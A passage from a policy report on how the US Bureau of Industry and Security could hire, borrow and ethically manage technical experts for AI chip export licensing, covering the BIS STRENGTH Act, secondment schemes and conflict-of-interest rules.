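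The optional sixth year in the House text would help BIS keep an expert through a long negotiation or the introduction of a new rule. The Senate text has no such option, although its closing provisions still refer to one.

In both texts, the power to appoint experts expires five years after the act becomes law. The Senate text clearly allows experts already in post to finish their terms. The House text protects them if "the Under Secretary terminates the authority", but does not cover expiry. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill, because a candidate considering a five-year job in the fourth year would want to know whether they could finish the term.

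### What the 25 experts would cost

The Congressional Budget Office, which projects the cost of legislation, expects each expert to cost about $390,000 a year in salary, benefits and operating expenses. Its *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) estimates a total cost of $45 million from fiscal 2026 to 2031.

The cost of $390,000 a year per expert is consistent with the $45 million total for 2027 to 2031. A full team of 25 would cost $9.75 million a year, which rounds to the $10 million that CBO shows for each year from 2028 to 2030. CBO assumes that BIS reaches 25 experts by the end of fiscal 2027, so it allows only $4 million for that year, enough to pay for about ten people all year. That $4 million plus four years at $9.75 million comes to $43 million. Rounding, the cost of the reports and a slightly higher figure of $11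 million for 2031 account for the other $2 million.

CBO's estimate for 2026 to 2036 is the same $45 million, so it includes no spending after 2031. But an expert appointed in 2030 could serve until 2035 if the final law lets people finish their terms. Each extra year with all 25 experts in post would add nearly $10 million. CBO also assumed that BIS would begin recruiting in fiscal 2026, but that year ended on 30 September without the bill becoming law.

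Unless Congress provided the money separately, BIS would have to find $9.75 million in its existing budget, or 12% of what Export Administration expected to spend in fiscal 2026. The same money could pay for about 246 retention bonuses of $39,580, more than one for every post in Export Administration. BIS could not award them that widely under current rules, but the comparison suggests that it should consider what it could do for its current engineers before spending the whole sum on new ones.

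### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without amendment on 22 April 2026, by 42 votes to 2, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Congress Docket's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) lists that vote as the last action on the House bill. AIP's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) lists only one action on the Senate bill, its introduction on 7 August.

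Shreve has also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) repeats the House text almost word for word. Members can vote on an amendment only if the House Rules Committee allows it, so offering one does not guarantee that it enters the bill.

The defence bill is in difficulty. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. By mid-November the Senate had not taken up its version, though committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, including both versions of the STRENGTH Act. Sponsors could reintroduce the Act in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Its support from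 both parties should help, but the committees would have to start again.

### Merit hiring and the five-year limit

The sponsors argue that BIS needs specialists to do its job and that the civil service has failed to provide them. Kamlager-Dove adds, in the Office of Rep. Jefferson Shreve's *Shreve Introduces Legislation To Protect Critical U.S. Technologies From China* (2026), that the loss of career technical experts in the previous year had significantly undermined BIS's ability to administer export controls. The May 2026 notice supports part of the sponsors' argument. BIS already had direct-hire authority for computer engineers but still offered them no more than the top of the grade 13 pay range.

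The notice also weakens their argument, because BIS did not fully use the power it had. It could have opened the posts to engineers outside government but chose not to. A new law would not help much if BIS kept recruiting the same way.

Competitive hiring is slow partly because it protects applicants from favouritism. Under the STRENGTH Act, a political appointee would decide which skills BIS lacked, whom to appoint and what to pay them. This discretion matters because BIS's licensing decisions can be worth billions of dollars to a single company. Neither text requires BIS to advertise the posts or to have other specialists assess the candidates. However, the bill would keep background checks and qualification requirements, and BIS would have to describe the experts' qualifications to Congress. The limit of 25 also keeps any abuse small. Without a change in the bill, BIS could reduce the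 risk further by advertising every post publicly and having engineers from other agencies interview the candidates.

The time limit is a more serious problem. If BIS hired 25 people within about a year, as CBO expects, their terms would also end within about a year of each other. The appointments would begin after the act became law, so a full five-year term would end after BIS had lost the power to make new appointments. BIS could then lose all of these experts in a short period and be unable to replace them under the same conditions. The House's extra year would only postpone this.

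Handovers would be difficult even before then. Both texts limit BIS to 25 of these experts at once, so if every post were full, a successor could not start until an expert had left. BIS could avoid this by keeping two or three posts vacant for handovers and spreading its appointments over several years. It would get less work from the experts in the first years but keep more of their knowledge when they left.

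Neither text gives the experts a route into permanent jobs. Anyone who wanted to stay would have to win an ordinary post, probably at lower pay. The act would therefore suit temporary needs, such as designing a way to identify linked data centres, better than work that continues for decades. BIS would still need permanent engineers to learn the experts' methods and apply them afterwards.

One advantage of fixed terms is that an engineer who would never choose a government career might agree to serve for three or five years and then return to industry. That return creates risks, since the engineer may join a company whose applications BIS reviews.

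### What draws people in and what drives them out

Matt Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than two decades, was one of the most senior career officials in Export Administration. He said BIS had trouble hiring and keeping people partly because they could earn more in industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. BIS told recruits about its mission and the chance to meet leaders in government and business. "You get a lot more responsibility a lot sooner," he said.

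This is one former official's experience, and it is better evidence of how BIS attracted people than of why they left. But it suggests that an agency can compete on more than pay. A young engineer who may spend years on one part of one product at a large chip company could soon be advising at BIS on whether a country should receive thousands of processors.

This appeal depends on how the agency treats its engineers. If managers give them only routine calculations, or never tell them what happened to their advice, BIS loses its main advantage over industry while the pay gap remains. Experience at BIS also makes people more valuable to other employers, since exporters need staff who understand how reviewers think. Borman, for example, became a trade lawyer at Akin.

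Even a modest change in turnover affects how much work a licensing agency can do. Suppose an agency needs 146 reviewers and loses 10% of them, or about 15 people, every year. If each post stays vacant for ten months and each new reviewer works at half speed for six, the agency loses the equivalent of about 16 reviewers. Halving the departures would recover 8 of those without adding any posts. Faster security investigations for replacements would also help, but the agency has more control over its own working conditions.

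An agency has to record why people leave and where they go to find out what would reduce departures. It should also record how many candidates refuse its offers, and whether the reason is pay, location or the wait for a clearance, because a refusal over pay needs a different remedy from a refusal after eight months of waiting. The STRENGTH Act would require BIS to tell Congress how many experts it had appointed and what effect they had. It would not require BIS to report how many candidates had refused or why, how long appointees stayed, why they left and where they went, or whether permanent engineers were leaving at the same time. The first report would be due within 180 days, which is too early to judge the scheme, because at recent clearance speeds many of the first experts would not yet have started work.

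## Borrowing experts: secondments, exchanges and fixed-term schemes

A licensing agency that needs a skill for only a year or two can borrow someone who has it instead of creating a permanent post. The usual method is a secondment, a temporary posting from one organisation to another, normally with a right to return. Governments also appoint experts for fixed terms or for a limited number of days a year. The agency has to choose the legal route carefully, because some exclude company employees and others prevent the expert from recommending a licence decision.

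| Route | Who pays | Who may take part | Longest stay | May the expert recommend a licence decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Home employer, agency or both | Staff of universities, certain non-profits, federally funded research centres, and state, local and tribal governments | 2 years, plus 2 | Yes, if the agency assigns that work |
| Defense Department talent exchange | The company | Company employees | 2 years, renewable up to 4 | Probably not |
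| Defense Department highly qualified expert | Defense Department | Specialists from outside the civil service | 5 years, plus 1 | Yes |
| Special government employee | The agency, or nobody | Outside specialists | 130 days in any 365 | Yes |
| Privately funded fellowship | A non-profit or foundation | People the funder selects | Usually 1 or 2 years | Depends on the legal route |
| Secondment into the British civil service | Home employer, which the department often reimburses | Employees of outside organisations | 2 years | Depends on what the department delegates |
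| US Tech Force | The agency | Early-career technologists and some company managers | 2 years for early-career recruits | Yes |

### Universities, laboratories and companies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the main American route for borrowing experts from universities and laboratories. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an agency can arrange an assignment by signing an agreement with the expert and the home employer, without OPM's approval. The assignment can be full-time, part-time or intermittent. The expert must have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days in a career position, which excludes graduate research assistants.

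Most borrowed experts come on detail and remain employees of their university or laboratory. A detailee can still fill an established federal post and lead a project, but cannot rate the performance of federal staff. OPM's guidance does not bar detailees from recommending official decisions, and the National Science Foundation has long relied on borrowed scientists to recommend which research to fund. BIS could therefore ask a borrowed engineer to recommend a licence decision, if its lawyers found no conflict of interest.

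But the Act does not cover companies. BIS could use it to borrow a chip designer from a university, but not from Nvidia.

The Defense Department has a separate law for exchanges with companies, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange*. An assignment lasts at least three months. The company keeps paying its employee and may not charge the cost to a federal contract. At least 20% of each year's assignments must come from small businesses.

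A company employee on this exchange may not do "inherently governmental" work, meaning work that only officials should perform. Federal policy guidance from 2011 lists approving licences as an example. A recommendation is not an approval, but the Defense Department's recommendation can delay or block an export, so a permanent official should make it. The visiting engineer could still explain how data-centre operators share work between sites.

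Until January 2021, Congress allowed a company employee to do inherently governmental work at the Defense Department if the Secretary requested it in writing. The intelligence agencies still have that option under their own exchange law (text reproduced by CustomsMobile).

The defence exchange also denies participants any non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Under this rule, an engineer from a cloud company could rarely read a competitor's licence application, because it would describe the competitor's customers and equipment. This makes the exchange more useful for teaching reviewers about a technology than for reviewing individual applications.

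BIS cannot use the Defense Department's law, but the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* (2021) identifies two routes that other agencies can use. An agency can take on an unpaid expert for up to a year if a statute or appropriation authorises it, as the Department of Homeland Security does with executives on loan from companies. With OPM's permission, an agency can also set up an industry exchange under a hiring rule called Schedule A(r), but the Partnership could not find one that had done so.

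### Fixed terms, part-time advisers and fellows

An expert who joins the government's own staff for a fixed term avoids many of these limits. Section 9903 of title 5 of the US Code lets the Defense Department appoint up to 2,500 highly qualified experts at a time, outside the normal hiring and pay rules. They are federal employees, so they can perform government functions. BIS has no equivalent power, though the BIS STRENGTH Act would give it a small one.

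A special government employee is an adviser who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. At eight hours a day, that is 1,040 hours. If each hard application needs 12 hours from a data-centre specialist, as in the earlier staffing example, one adviser could contribute to 86 applications a year. The actual number would be lower, because the adviser also needs training and may be unavailable during the 30 days a reviewing agency has to make its recommendation.

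Privately funded fellowships shift the cost to a non-profit or foundation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. An agency still needs a legal route to bring in a fellow, such as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The 90-day prior-employment rule for assignments under the Act can be an obstacle if the non-profit has only just hired the fellow.

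Other fellowships put fellows on the government's payroll. FedScoop reports that 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows began one-year terms at 10 agencies in 2026. They are experienced technologists, but there are too few of them for a licensing agency to count on getting one.

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's Recruitment Principles make an exception for secondments of up to two years. A secondee who wants to stay permanently normally has to compete for a post. Britain has no general list of work reserved for permanent officials. Ministers are responsible for export licences, and the department decides what a secondee may prepare for them.

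### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025, aiming to recruit about 1,000 technologists in its first cohort. Most are early in their careers. They take two-year jobs as federal employees and can then stay in government or move to industry. By June 2026, 37 companies had joined as partners, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The partners include Nvidia and AMD, whose chips need export licences from BIS.

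Tech Force's partner companies provide training and nominate some of their own employees for temporary service. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that managers from these companies would take unpaid leave to join. Unlike participants in the Defense Department's exchange, they would not draw company pay while serving, but they would still have jobs to return to.

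OPM screens applicants and sends agencies a shared list to choose from. By April it had circulated just over 700 names, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. Of these, 353 were candidates for software engineering and 201 for data science, and most of the rest were product managers. BIS could use such people to study cloud services and AI training, but it would have to look elsewhere for chip designers.

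Screening applicants centrally did not prevent delays later in the process. In May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. That number rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers, roughly half*. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that bringing recruits on board took a long time.

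Even so, the programme is large for its kind. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in about a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But the government lost more than 16,500 IT workers between January 2025 and June 2026, so the programme's 500 recruits replaced only about 3% of them.

Kupor, OPM's director, did not break down the 500 by office, so it is unclear whether any work on export licences or test AI models. The Treasury Department's chief information officer said in April that he had recruited more than 100. Fellows at the Commerce Department, which contains both BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would join the department directly and work on projects it had identified (Department of Commerce, 2026). Either body could therefore receive fellows, but its managers would have to ask for them and propose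 a project.

CAISI, which tests AI models, can also bring people in through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In November, Kupor said OPM would introduce recruitment tracks for particular departments, as the Pentagon already had (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). With its own track, Commerce could advertise specifically for people who understand chips, data centres or model testing.

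### How often agencies use exchanges

Agencies have made little use of most exchange schemes. In 2002 Congress created the Information Technology Exchange Program to let agencies and companies swap specialists. Four years later, with one year left to start any exchanges, GAO's *Information Technology* (2006) found that seven agencies had signed up but none had completed an exchange. Only three agencies, including the Commerce Department, had an approved plan.

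Only one agency had tried to negotiate an exchange, and the company withdrew because it could not charge its employee's salary to its government contracts. Other companies feared that sending someone to an agency would disqualify them from bidding for that agency's work. The skills that agencies wanted most were also scarce in industry. Data-centre engineers could be hard to borrow for the same reason, since cloud companies need them for their own construction projects.

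The Defense Department's exchange has the same ban on charging salaries to contracts. It began as a pilot with 13 participants, announced in the Department of Defense's *DOD Launches Talent Exchange Pilot Program to Strengthen the Acquisition Workforce*. According to the Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026), the department expects more companies to take part now that Congress has removed some restrictions on what participants may do after they return. The fact sheet gives no figures on whether participation has increased.

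The Intergovernmental Personnel Act has produced more assignments, but still few. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration, which GAO chose because they seemed likely to use the Act often. From fiscal 2016 to 2020, fewer than 100 outside participants a year began assignments at each agency, making up less than 1% of its civilian workforce.

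Officials told GAO that many managers did not know about the Act and that tight salary limits put off some candidates. Home employers were also reluctant to lose their best people. Some universities could not afford to pay any of the salary, so NASA abandoned its policy of asking them to cover at least 10%. At the Energy Department, by contrast, the home employer paid at least 15% of the cost in seven of the nine agreements that GAO examined, saving the department about $230,000 in total.

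Even a scheme confined to the government can fail if managers will not release their staff. A 2022 law let federal cybersecurity employees spend six to twelve months at another agency. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that 8 of 634 applicants had completed a rotation. Many applicants were ineligible, and managers often gave little support. OPM has effectively suspended the scheme.

The audits provide much better evidence on how many experts took part in the schemes than on what they achieved. Officials at the four agencies in the 2022 audit credited the Act with bringing in leading scientists, including one who managed AI research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and contributed to advances in voice recognition. None of the four agencies formally evaluated the performance of its detailees, and the law did not require them to. The evidence of benefit therefore comes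 mainly from people who ran or joined the schemes.

### The steps of a secondment

The agency should first write down the question it wants the expert to answer. A request for "help with AI" is too vague to show what kind of person it needs or when the work is finished. Under the remote-access rule, BIS might ask how a licensing officer can tell from an application whether two data centres share workloads. The expert would produce a checklist, a list of documents to request from applicants, and some worked examples.

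Customs and Border Protection borrowed an executive from Disney to improve airport queues. The work led to better signs, videos and clocks showing the waiting time, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Passengers could keep using these after the executive left. A licensing agency should also aim for results that its staff can use without the expert.

The legal route depends on where the expert works and how often BIS needs advice. A university network engineer could join BIS under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, while an engineer from a cloud company could take unpaid leave and become a temporary federal employee. If BIS needs only occasional advice, it could appoint the engineer as a special government employee. The agreement should state the aims, who pays, who supervises the work and whether the engineer may make recommendations.

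The agency should start the security clearance before the posting begins, or look for someone who already has one. Many staff at the national laboratories have clearances, and most of those laboratories qualify under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

Before the expert arrives, the agency should also decide which files they may see. An engineer designing a checklist could work from closed applications with the companies' names removed. If the work requires current applications, the agency should first list the companies whose cases the engineer must not handle.

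The agency should pair the expert with a permanent licensing officer from the first week. At first, the expert works through applications while the officer watches and asks questions. Later, the officer works through them and the expert only checks the officer's reasoning. By the final months, the officer should be able to handle a new application without help. In return, the officer can teach the expert the regulations.

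They should write down the method as they develop it, including the approaches they rejected and why. Otherwise a later officer may repeat the same mistakes. Before the posting ends, a second officer who did not help develop the checklist should try it on a recent application. If that officer gets stuck, the expert can still correct it.

### What a 24-month posting delivers

Suppose that BIS borrows an engineer for 24 months at a cost of $25,000 a month, or $600,000 in total. Assume that clearance takes 8 months, about the recent average for Top Secret, that training takes 3, and that the final 2 months go on handover. If the clearance starts on the engineer's first day and training has to wait for it, only 11 months remain for the work:

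24 − 8 − 3 − 2 = 11 months

BIS would be paying about $54,500 for each productive month. It could reduce this cost by training the engineer during the wait, or by completing the clearance before the posting starts. The length of the posting also matters:

| Arrangement | Length (months) | Months lost | Productive months | Share of posting | Cost per productive month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance after arrival, then training | 24 | 13 | 11 | 46% | $54,500 |
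| Training during the wait for clearance | 24 | 10 | 14 | 58% | $42,900 |
| Clearance before arrival | 24 | 5 | 19 | 79% | $31,600 |
| Clearance before arrival, shorter posting | 12 | 5 | 7 | 58% | $42,900 |
| Clearance after arrival, with a two-year extension | 48 | 13 | 35 | 73% | $34,300 |

A 12-month posting would produce nothing if the engineer had to be cleared and then trained after arriving, because clearance, training and handover would take 13 months. Clearing the engineer before a 24-month posting starts makes the best use of the posting, but it does not bring help any sooner. BIS would still wait 8 months for the clearance and 3 for training, so an engineer requested in December 2026 would become productive in November 2027. Training the engineer during the wait for clearance would bring that forward to August 2027. An engineer who already held a usable clearance could be productive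 in March 2027.

The calculation so far leaves out the permanent officer's time. If the officer spends a fifth of the 24 months working with the engineer, that takes 4.8 months from other work, and the net gain in the first arrangement falls from 11 months to 6.2. BIS recovers some of this time later if the officer can use the new skill after the engineer leaves, which is why the pairing is worthwhile.

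Assuming 1,500 productive hours a year, as before, or 125 a month, eleven months provide 1,375 hours, enough to spend 12 hours on each of about 115 hard applications. Nineteen months would cover about 198. If the engineer instead spent the time developing a method that saved other reviewers 4 hours on each of 1,000 applications, it would save 4,000 hours. A secondment can therefore achieve more by improving the work of permanent staff than by adding a reviewer.

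### Current knowledge against lost memory

The best argument for secondments is that borrowed experts know how companies work today. An engineer who recently designed a data-centre network knows which records show how operators share computing work between sites. A permanent officer can learn this too, but the knowledge will go out of date as the technology changes. Officials at all four agencies in GAO's 2022 audit said the Intergovernmental Personnel Act had brought them technical skills they otherwise had trouble obtaining.

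Officials also told GAO that these assignments were quicker and easier to arrange than permanent hiring. They often recruited people they already knew through research partnerships, which avoids advertising a job but favours experts with connections to the agency. Borrowed experts went through the same background checks as permanent staff, so the speed advantage is greatest for people who already have clearances or for work that needs none. GAO did not compare how long borrowing and permanent hiring took, so the evidence that borrowing is faster is weaker than the evidence that agencies obtained scarce skills.

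The main objection to secondments is that the agency loses the expert's knowledge when the expert leaves. BIS has had this problem with its own employees: nobody still at the bureau could say what had become of its 2016 workforce plan. Secondments make such losses predictable, because everyone knows from the start roughly when the expert will leave. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments, and says the programme is not a means of changing careers.

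Fixed-term employees are easier to keep. The U.S. Digital Corps hires early-career technologists for federal agencies. Kuang (2026) reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of the 71 fellows who graduated in summer 2026 continued in full-time government jobs. These fellows had chosen to begin their careers in government, so a smaller share of senior engineers on leave from Nvidia would probably stay. But the result suggests that BIS could use a fixed-term scheme to recruit permanent staff as well as to fill a temporary gap.

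An agency that depends on borrowed experts also risks losing them early. Under both the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and the Defense Department's exchange, the home employer can end a posting at any time. An assignment under the Act also ends immediately if the expert leaves the home employer. An agency whose only data-centre specialist is on loan could lose that expertise in the middle of a difficult application.

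The audits describe no licensing agency that became dependent in this way, and most of the schemes have been too small to make a whole agency dependent. But a small licensing team could come to depend on a single person. BIS should therefore use secondments mainly to develop methods and train permanent officers.

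## Preventing conflicts of interest and protecting company secrets

An engineer who joins BIS on loan from a chip company might have to review a licence application from that company, its customer or its rival. The engineer would also see confidential files, which may include designs and sales plans useful to a competitor. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so an engineer who knows these chips well has probably worked for one of the applicants.

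### The criminal law and its exceptions

The main safeguard against conflicts of interest is 18 U.S.C. § 208, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances. Recommendations and advice count as taking part, so an engineer cannot avoid the ban by leaving the final decision to a permanent officer. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if it is wilful.

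Employees must also consider the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, any organisation that employs them, and any company with which they are discussing or have arranged a job. A permanent licensing officer who starts talking to Nvidia about a post must therefore stop working on Nvidia's applications, a step called recusal.

Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the ban applies only if the matter has a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, so a remote possibility of gain does not trigger it.

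The law allows three main exceptions:

- Regulations exempt small holdings. The limit has long been $15,000 in listed companies that are parties to a case, though an agency should check the current figure.
- The official who appoints an employee can grant a waiver after full disclosure, by finding in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. The employee must have the waiver before starting work on the matter.
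- A part-time adviser on a federal advisory committee can receive a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. This is easier to satisfy, because the interest can be large if the need is great enough.

### Part-time advisers and former officials

Section 208 applies in full to part-time advisers appointed as special government employees, but some other rules are less strict for them. Section 209 prohibits most federal employees from taking a private salary for their government work, but exempts special government employees and people who serve without pay. A chip company could therefore keep paying an engineer who advises BIS two days a week. Congress had a reason to allow this, since few people would give up a career for occasional government work. But as a result, advisers with current ties to industry face the less strict rules.

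Section 207 limits what people do after they leave government. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. In 2025 this one-year ban applied to people with basic pay of about $195,200 or more, which could include some experts hired under the BIS STRENGTH Act but not a grade 13 engineer.

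These bans cover contact with the government, so they generally do not stop an engineer from returning to a chip company and working on a product that competes with one the engineer reviewed in a licence application.

### Keeping applications confidential

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to keep licence applications, classification requests and licensing decisions from the public. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the Commerce Secretary can release them only after finding that doing so is in the national interest. In a case under an earlier export law, reproduced by Justia, the Commerce Department argued that even the identities of licence holders could reveal competitively significant information when combined with other available facts.

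Congress and GAO can still obtain the files. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can request them, but the committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

The Act does not specify who inside BIS should see a given application. A separate criminal law punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets, but it would be hard to prove that an engineer had used a competitor's sales plan from memory two years later. Recusal alone is not enough if the engineer can still read the file. BIS can reduce the risk by giving borrowed engineers access only to the applications assigned to them and recording every file they open.

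Confidentiality also makes favouritism harder to detect. Anyone may request a copy of a section 208 waiver, although the agency can withhold parts of it. The public cannot see the licence applications that the employee then handled. Only Congress, GAO and other officials can compare the waiver with those applications.

### An engineer on leave from a chip designer

Suppose BIS hires an engineer for two years as a temporary employee. The engineer is on unpaid leave from a chip designer, has a right to return, and has $400,000 of unvested shares, which the company has promised to hand over if the engineer stays with it. Each year the licensing team receives 200 hard applications, each needing 12 hours from a chip specialist. These numbers are assumptions.

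| Type of application | Number a year | On leave, with shares | On leave, shares given up | Resigned, no shares, first year | Resigned, no shares, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the engineer's company | 70 | No | No | No | Yes |
| From a customer or supplier, with an effect on the company | 30 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From a rival competing for the same buyers | 40 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
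| No direct effect on the company | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applications the engineer may handle | | 60 | 60 | 130 | 200 |
| Hours of work available | | 720 | 720 | 1,560 | 2,400 |
| Share of 1,500 productive hours used | | 48% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

An engineer on leave from a company clearly should not review that company's own applications. The same applies to an application from a server maker whose machines contain the company's chips, because approval would lead to more chip sales. A rival's application is harder to judge. If both companies want the same order, a denial for one directly helps the other, but in other cases the effect may be too weak to count as a conflict. If half of the 40 rival applications had no direct effect on the engineer's company, the engineer could work on 80 applications and use 64% of the available time.

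With only 60 applications to review, the engineer has 780 spare hours a year. At the $25,000 a month assumed earlier for a borrowed expert, each hour of casework would cost $417 instead of $200. BIS could use the spare time for training, but it would still need someone else to review the other 140 applications. A second engineer from a rival chip designer would be little help, since each engineer would often have to step aside from applications by both companies. A university engineer who owns no shares in chip companies would be a better choice.

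Giving up the shares does not remove the conflict while the engineer is on leave from the company, because section 208 treats an employer's financial interests as the engineer's own. The engineer cannot sell unvested shares, only surrender them or persuade the company to release them early. An early payment of more than $10,000 outside the company's normal pay plan can bar the engineer from cases involving the company for two years. The engineer can sell vested shares, and the Office of Government Ethics can let regular employees, but not special government employees, postpone capital gains tax on a sale that ethics rules require.

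Resigning makes the most difference to how many applications an engineer can review. An engineer with no shares in the former employer and no promise of a job there would normally stay off its cases for one year under a separate impartiality rule, and could then work on all 200 applications. But resigning could mean losing $400,000 of shares to take a government job that pays at most $316,644 over two years, at the top of grade 13.

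It also creates a new risk to confidentiality, because the engineer could now read 40 applications from the old company's rivals and later go back to that company. BIS could keep those applications away from the engineer, who would then have 90 to work on in the first year, or 72% of a full workload.

Experts who advise only on general parameters can still have a conflict of interest. A rule that affects a small, identifiable group of companies is a "particular matter" under section 208. Changing the performance threshold for AI chips would affect a handful of designers, so an engineer on leave from one of them would need a waiver to recommend a new one. The regulations are less strict for academics. A professor on leave may work on a general rule that affects their university, provided that it does not affect that university differently from others.

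The engineer could safely explain to licensing officers how chips exchange data or why peak performance differs from real performance. Designing a checklist that BIS will use to decide applications is riskier, so the engineer should first get written advice from an ethics official.

### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He was a special government employee and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He did not review licences, but he presided over a loosening of limits on AI chip exports to China, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

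In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (quoted in The Lever), which covered rules and policies that affect the industry as a whole. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to him personally.

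Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, challenged the waiver in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The White House had reasoned that Sacks's remaining private investments in digital-asset companies made up less than 3.8% of his portfolio, too little to affect his integrity. Considering total wealth makes sense because people care less about a small part of it, but 3.8% of a $1 billion portfolio is $38 million, while 3.8% of an engineer's $500,000 is $19,000. Warren also pointed out that nobody outside government could check the percentage, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

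The dispute later widened to AI. Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers a "sham" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. But in the March waiver, as Warren quotes it, the White House wrote that it had consulted the office and that the decision was its own.

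Warren and seven other lawmakers also questioned how long he had served. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025), they calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work, and his firm said he was dividing his weeks to stay within the limit. Under federal ethics guidance, a day counts if he did more than trivial government work, even by email from California. Neither side could prove its case because no record of his days had been published.

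Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying he had reached the limit, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Because the council is a federal advisory committee, its special government employees can receive the waiver granted when the need for their services outweighs the conflict.

Sacks's critics have documented his financial interests but have not shown that those interests changed a decision. Still, a licensing agency that granted waivers on similar reasoning would struggle to convince a rejected applicant that it had been fair. The problem would be worse if the waivers went to officials who handle individual cases. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) describes a waiver that let an investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hold shares in companies under investigation. The equivalent at BIS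 would be a waiver that let a licensing officer own shares in the applicant.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the U.S. Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were to advise senior leaders while keeping their private-sector jobs. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab.

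Critics objected that some of the executives' companies had Pentagon contracts. In El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026), the security analyst and Iraq veteran Shannon Szukala argued that giving the executives military rank, instead of making them technical advisers, had serious implications for ethical integrity and public trust. The Army said from the start that the executives would not make purchasing decisions. But advice can influence a purchase long before anyone chooses a supplier, and according to early reports, the executives would not recuse themselves from Pentagon business.

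By June 2026 the Army was describing much stricter rules. Officers had to recuse themselves from any matter affecting their finances, according to a spokesperson cited in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). They also had to disclose their finances confidentially, take ethics training every year and have lawyers review each task. When three more executives joined that month, the Army gave them no projects until it had reviewed their disclosure forms, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

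The rules prevented the Army from using Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, on the subject he probably knew best. The Army's own chief technology officer said that Sankar could not work on AI programmes as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. Reviewing each task also takes time, and an officer may serve only 112 hours a year. If the lawyers and the officer together spent 10 hours on ethics checks, that would equal 9% of the officer's time. A licensing agency could shorten these reviews by agreeing the tasks before the expert starts.

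### Privately funded fellows

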